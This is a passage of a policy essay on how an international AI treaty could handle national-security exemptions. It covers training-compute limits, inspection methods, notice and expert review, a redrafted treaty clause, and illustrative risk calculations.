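Choosing the computing limit is a more practical difficulty. Nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous model, and the answer changes as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability after three years with a twenty-seventh of the computing. The members would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, as the MIRI draft does.

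### Exempting secrets but not the computing

A clause could let a state withhold "the purpose, data, design and users of a model, but not the computing used to train it". Inspectors can check some of this without reading any files, by examining the cables that connect the chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues note that slow cables would therefore let a data centre run its models but not train new ones.

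Even crude measurements can reveal military secrets. If a rival could see an army's power use hour by hour, a sudden rise might warn it of an attack. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of problem a "security-transparency tradeoff". A sealed meter could partly solve it by reporting only whether the total has passed the limit, and only after a delay.

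Rivals have accepted measurements of this kind before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors were stationed outside former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh the larger vehicles that came out, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the plants. The equipment for AI is less ready. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report on their own use and resist tampering by a capable state. Until then, a military would have to accept inspectors on site or switch off some of its chips.

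### Notice, review, votes and expiry dates

The services agreement requires members to report security measures they have "taken" and when those measures end, but not to give notice in advance. Members also don't have to report when they withhold information under the exception. An AI clause would need to be stricter on both points, for example by requiring a state to give "the size, place and dates of any exempt training at least 60 days before it begins".

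Notice gives a rival two months to start its own run or sabotage the first one. But secrecy also makes rivals assume the worst, and under MIRI's path to an agreement, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs well before they accept any limits. A cheating government would not give notice, but that failure would be easy to prove once somebody found the training run. France broke its duty to give Djibouti reasons and still kept the benefit of its exception, so the AI clause should say that a state that gives no notice loses the exemption.

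A confidential review could cover what the notice leaves out. The clause might require three experts with security clearance to confirm that a run is safe and within the absolute limit. The state would choose one expert, the other members would choose another, and both sides would agree on the third. The experts would read the documents on the state's premises, take no copies and publish only their conclusion.

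An intelligence agency would suspect that the other members' expert was a spy, and the other members might suspect that the state had deceived all three. Scher and colleagues address the first concern in their challenge inspections by requiring both the inspected state and the accuser to approve each inspector. A state could still reject every competent candidate, so the clause would need a deadline after which the state had to choose from a list. The other members could trust the conclusion more if the sealed meters also confirmed the size of the run.

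An AI clause could require a two-thirds vote to approve military training, as MIRI's web version does for a carve-out. That looks stricter, but governments would probably vote with their allies whether or not the run was safe. A rival would oppose every application, and a large enough alliance could approve its own. Refusing every application would at least enforce the limit, but a military that is certain of refusal has little reason to apply. Experts can better judge whether a run is safe, and members' votes would be more useful for setting the limits that apply to everyone.

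The exemption could lapse after a fixed period, such as six months, but governments tend to renew emergency powers. American presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Requiring a new notice and a new review each time would make renewal harder. A more basic problem is that a government would still have the finished model after its permission to train expired, and nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. An expiry date can end access to chips and permission to train, but it can't undo training that has already happened, so it has to come with a check before the training starts.

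### Why trade-style rebalancing transfers badly

Rebalancing can work in trade because an arbitrator can calculate the loss from a tariff, and the exporter's government can then impose duties that cost the other side the same amount.

Suppose instead that A's exempt programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If B starts an equally dangerous programme, B may restore the military balance, but the combined risk rises to about 2 in 1,000. Everyone bears the extra risk, including B and countries with no such programme.

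Compensation does not solve this problem. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, A's programme causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, spread across the world. A cut in A's duty on fish and furniture would not make up for that. Compensation would also let a rich country buy the right to endanger others. B could set the compensation so high that the programme was no longer worthwhile for A, but that would be a penalty, because its purpose would be to stop the programme rather than offset the losses.

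Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could still order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, whereas Ukraine waited 31 months for a ruling. However, the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

Restricting the supply of chips is probably the best-targeted penalty, since AI chips typically last only a few years and very few companies can make the best ones. The draft already presumes that members will refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, and it could treat a violator the same way. A cut-off would hurt China more than the United States, because China's own production of AI computing is only about 4% of the American level, according to Mahmood (2026) in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*.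 But American companies also depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. A cut-off would also work slowly, because the violator would keep the chips it already had, so an agreement needs inspectors who can stop a run while it is under way.

### A redrafted clause

The clause below combines the strongest devices. It sets an ordinary limit that applies to everyone and an absolute limit three times higher, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a military that trained systems up to the absolute limit would be about one year ahead of what civilian developers could train.

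> 1. No Party shall train an AI model above the absolute limit or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. No circumstance excuses a breach of this paragraph, including war, necessity, a threat to essential security interests or a breach by another Party.
>
> 2. A Party may withhold the purpose, data, design and users of a model if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It may not withhold the location and number of its AI chips or the total computing used in training, and shall let inspectors verify them.
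>
> 3. A Party may train a model for its armed forces between the ordinary and the absolute limit if
>
> (a) it notifies the other Parties of the size, place and dates of the training at least 60 days before it begins;
>
> (b) three cleared experts find, in confidence, that the training will stay within the absolute limit and meet the safety rules of this Agreement; and
>
> (c) it completes the training within six months of the experts' finding.
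>
> 4. A Party that has not met every condition in paragraph 3 may not rely on it. If training appears to breach this Article, inspectors may halt it until a panel rules.

Under the earlier clause modelled on Article XXI, A's defence ministry could probably order a model with ten times the permitted computing and defend it as military supply. The redrafted clause changes the result:

| Question | Article XXI-style clause | Redrafted clause |
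|---|---|---|
| May A train the model? | Probably | No, because it exceeds the absolute limit |
| Does A's reason matter? | Yes, but A largely judges it for itself | No |
| What may A keep secret? | Anything it considers sensitive, including the site | The model's purpose, data, design and users |
| When can others step in? | After a complaint, and probably after the training | Before and during the training |
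| May B respond with its own oversized model? | Perhaps, by citing an emergency | No, but B can ask inspectors to stop A's |

If A reduced the model to twice the ordinary limit, it could go ahead once it had given notice and satisfied the experts. It would not have to tell B whether the model was for defending networks or planning submarine patrols. If A trained the larger model in secret and was caught, it would have no security defence.

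Paragraph 1 has to mention necessity and other states' breaches because general international law sometimes lets a state rely on them. A treaty can override both rules. Self-defence is harder to exclude. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter to justify attacks on superintelligence projects, and A could cite it to justify a training run. Months of training would be an odd response to an armed attack, but the treaty's drafters can't stop a government from making the argument.

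### How much participation would the restrictions cost?

The notice and review rules would probably drive away fewer states than the absolute limit, because they leave a military free to train some larger models. The absolute limit would require a government to give up a possible lead over its rivals, so the level of the limit would matter a great deal.

Mahmood argues that past bilateral agreements on strategic arms came about when the two sides were equal or one had concluded it could not win the competition. Some estimates put American AI companies six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he reports that some American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

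If the members set the absolute limit near the largest American model, China could catch up while the United States stood still. If they set it far below, both countries would keep their existing models and China would stay behind. Washington would dislike the first option and Beijing the second. A broad exception is tempting to negotiators because it avoids this argument by letting both countries continue.

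A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a broad exception could affect the risk. Suppose the world has twelve AI projects. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if unrestricted, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it complies with the agreement. A broad exception leaves two government projects unrestricted. The right-hand column assumes that these two are five times as dangerous as other unrestricted projects.

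| | Equal danger | Government projects five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk with no agreement | 1.19% | 1.98% |
| Annual risk with a broad exception | 0.21% | 1.01% |
| Annual risk if all comply with the redrafted clause | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| Chance of acceptance at which insisting on the redrafted clause breaks even | 83% | 50% |

The last row assumes that governments would certainly accept the broad exception and would sign nothing if they rejected the stricter, redrafted clause. Those assumptions make the case for a broad exception fairly strong. If unrestricted projects are all equally dangerous, negotiators should insist on the redrafted clause only if they think it has more than an 83% chance of being accepted.

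But negotiators lose little by proposing the redrafted clause first and falling back on a weaker one if needed, unless the proposal itself ends the talks. Limits also have some support inside the industry. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. These employees don't decide what the Pentagon will accept, but their request would make it harder to claim that only outsiders want limits.

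### Can inspectors check the limit without learning the secrets?

If inspectors can't check the absolute limit, governments that obey it will suspect that others don't. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that others can verify and audit. This is more plausible for a company that opens its records than for a military base that other governments have never seen.

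AI might eventually help narrow the exemption. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. An army's agents could then refuse to start a training run larger than the treaty allows. Other states would still have to confirm that the army was using those agents and not unrestricted versions, so the problem of access to military systems would remain.

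A ban that cannot be verified could also push programmes into hiding. An announced military project with outside experts may be safer than a secret one with none, even if the announced project is larger. This is a good reason to leave governments some lawful room under paragraph 3, but a weaker reason to drop the absolute limit, because a government that wants to hide a project could still do so under a broad exception.

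The history of nuclear test bans suggests how an agreement might begin when verification is poor. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the number of on-site inspections allowed each year summed up the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban in early 1963. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never settled on a figure. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but exempted underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them.

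The two countries later narrowed the exemption. In 1974 they agreed on the 150-kiloton cap for underground tests, but it entered into force only in 1990, after they had settled on better ways to verify it. AI negotiators could likewise start by limiting the data centres they can check, then extend the limit to others as verification technology improves. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given model would fall by a factor of more than 200 during a delay of even five years, and smaller training runs are harder to find.
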